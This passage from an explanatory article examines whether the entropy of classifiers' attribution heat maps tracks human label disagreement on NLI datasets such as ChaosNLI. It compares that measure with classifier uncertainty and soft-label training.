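Models with billions of parameters may behave differently. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses entropy to measure how widely attribution scores spread in four language models that write out their reasoning. DS-Qwen3-8B generally had the highest entropy and Qwen3-8B the next highest, even after a partial correction for their longer reasoning. Judging by their names, both have eight billion parameters, so size alone doesn't determine the spread. But the comparison doesn't relate entropy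 to accuracy, and explaining a step in a chain of reasoning is a different task from explaining a label. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether more accurate large models have broader explanations of their classifications.

### Texts that people label differently

Testing whether a simple explanation indicates a clear-cut text requires a measure of how clear-cut the text is. One way to get this is to ask many people to label the text. Researchers call it human label variation when people give the same text different labels for legitimate reasons, such as different readings of a word. For example, if a photo caption reads "A woman is holding a baby", some people will accept that "A mother is holding her child" follows from it, and others will object that the woman could be a nurse.

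To build ChaosNLI, a dataset for studying such cases, Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 labels for each item in parts of three existing datasets, including SNLI and MNLI (*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, 2020). For SNLI, annotators read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false (*SHALA-LLM*, 2026). MNLI extends the task to a wider range of written and spoken English.

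Sinha and colleagues expected classifiers to have more complex explanations for texts on which people had no clear consensus. For 67 of the 72 classifiers, disagreement among people had no statistically significant correlation with the explanations' entropy. The other five had correlations between 0.10 and 0.12, so disagreement accounted for at most about 1.4% of the variation in the explanations' entropy ranks. The researchers don't state their significance threshold, but if they used the usual 5%, three or four of the 72 correlations would be expected to be significant by chance even if disagreement and entropy were unrelated.

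The relation isn't strong, so the results don't support using heat maps to predict whether people will disagree about a text. For example, they don't justify having a content-moderation system send posts with broad heat maps to a human reviewer. Similarly, a reader who sees one bright word shouldn't assume that everyone would agree on the label.

But the lack of a relation doesn't show that the explanations are wrong, because there was never a strong reason to expect entropy to follow disagreement closely. A single word can make a text ambiguous. In the example with the baby, the whole disagreement is about "mother", so an explanation that puts most of its weight on that word would describe the problem well. A review that praises a film's acting, script and music is clear-cut but may need a broad explanation.

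The choice of texts may also have made a relation look weaker than it is. Nie and colleagues took only items from SNLI and MNLI on which exactly three of the original five annotators had agreed, so most of the clearest items are missing. Correlations shrink when the data cover a narrow range. If the selection halved the spread of disagreement, a correlation of 0.30 across all texts would appear as about 0.16. The real reduction is probably smaller, since five votes give only a rough estimate of disagreement and some of the selected items proved fairly clear when 100 people labelled them.

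### The classifier's own uncertainty

The probabilities a classifier gives to the labels are a more obvious sign of difficulty than its heat map. Mickus and colleagues tested how well these and other measures match human disagreement on ChaosNLI, using the 24 BERT versions and a second group of classifiers built on five language models with around a billion parameters.

They measured human disagreement in two ways. Dissensus is the share of people who did not choose the most popular label. Label entropy is the entropy of the shares of people choosing each label, so it also reflects how the remaining people split among the other labels. If 100 people split 60–40 between two labels, dissensus is 0.40 and label entropy is 0.97 bits. If they split 60–20–20 among three, dissensus is still 0.40, but label entropy rises to 1.37 bits.

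The table shows how some of the measures taken from the models correlate with label entropy. Average uncertainty is the entropy of a classifier's label probabilities, averaged over the group.

| Measure | SNLI, BERT versions | SNLI, larger models | MNLI, BERT versions | MNLI, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average uncertainty | 0.39 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Share of classifiers that got the text wrong | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
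| Low probability for the correct label during training | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

On SNLI, the BERT classifiers' uncertainty predicted human disagreement moderately well, and much better than attribution entropy did in the poster. The comparison somewhat favors uncertainty, because Mickus and colleagues averaged over 24 classifiers, which cancels out individual quirks, while the poster treats each classifier separately. On MNLI, the BERT classifiers' uncertainty was useless for predicting disagreement. A method that flags ambiguous texts in one dataset may therefore fail on another, even when the task is the same.

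The second and third measures require the correct label, so they can't be used on new, unlabeled texts. They did better because classifiers can be confidently wrong. Among SNLI texts that most of the BERT classifiers got right, average uncertainty rose as more classifiers failed (correlation 0.82). Among texts that most got wrong, it fell as more failed (correlation −0.60). If more confident predictions have more concise explanations, as seems to be the case on SNLI, some of the most concise explanations may be for these shared mistakes.

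Training contributes to this overconfidence. Developers usually give a classifier only the most popular label for each text, and training penalises any probability the classifier gives to other labels. Training therefore treats a text on which people split 60–40 the same as one on which they all agreed.

An alternative is to train on soft labels, which are the shares of annotators who chose each label. Mickus and colleagues tried this with DynaSent, a sentiment dataset with five labels per sentence. For the larger models, the correlation between average uncertainty and human disagreement rose from 0.12 to 0.20. For the BERT versions, it rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. When they repeated the experiment with more data and an uneven mix of labels, soft labels didn't help the BERT versions.

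Soft labels don't reliably make explanations broader either. Muscato and colleagues trained some of their hate-speech classifiers on soft labels together with soft rationales, which grade each word's importance using all the annotators' marks. With one training method, this raised the entropy on HateXplain from 0.009 to 0.017 or 0.058, depending on the details of training, but with the other it lowered the entropy from 0.080 to 0.076 or 0.065. These are averages over all posts, so the entropy could still have risen on the posts that divided the annotators and fallen on the rest.
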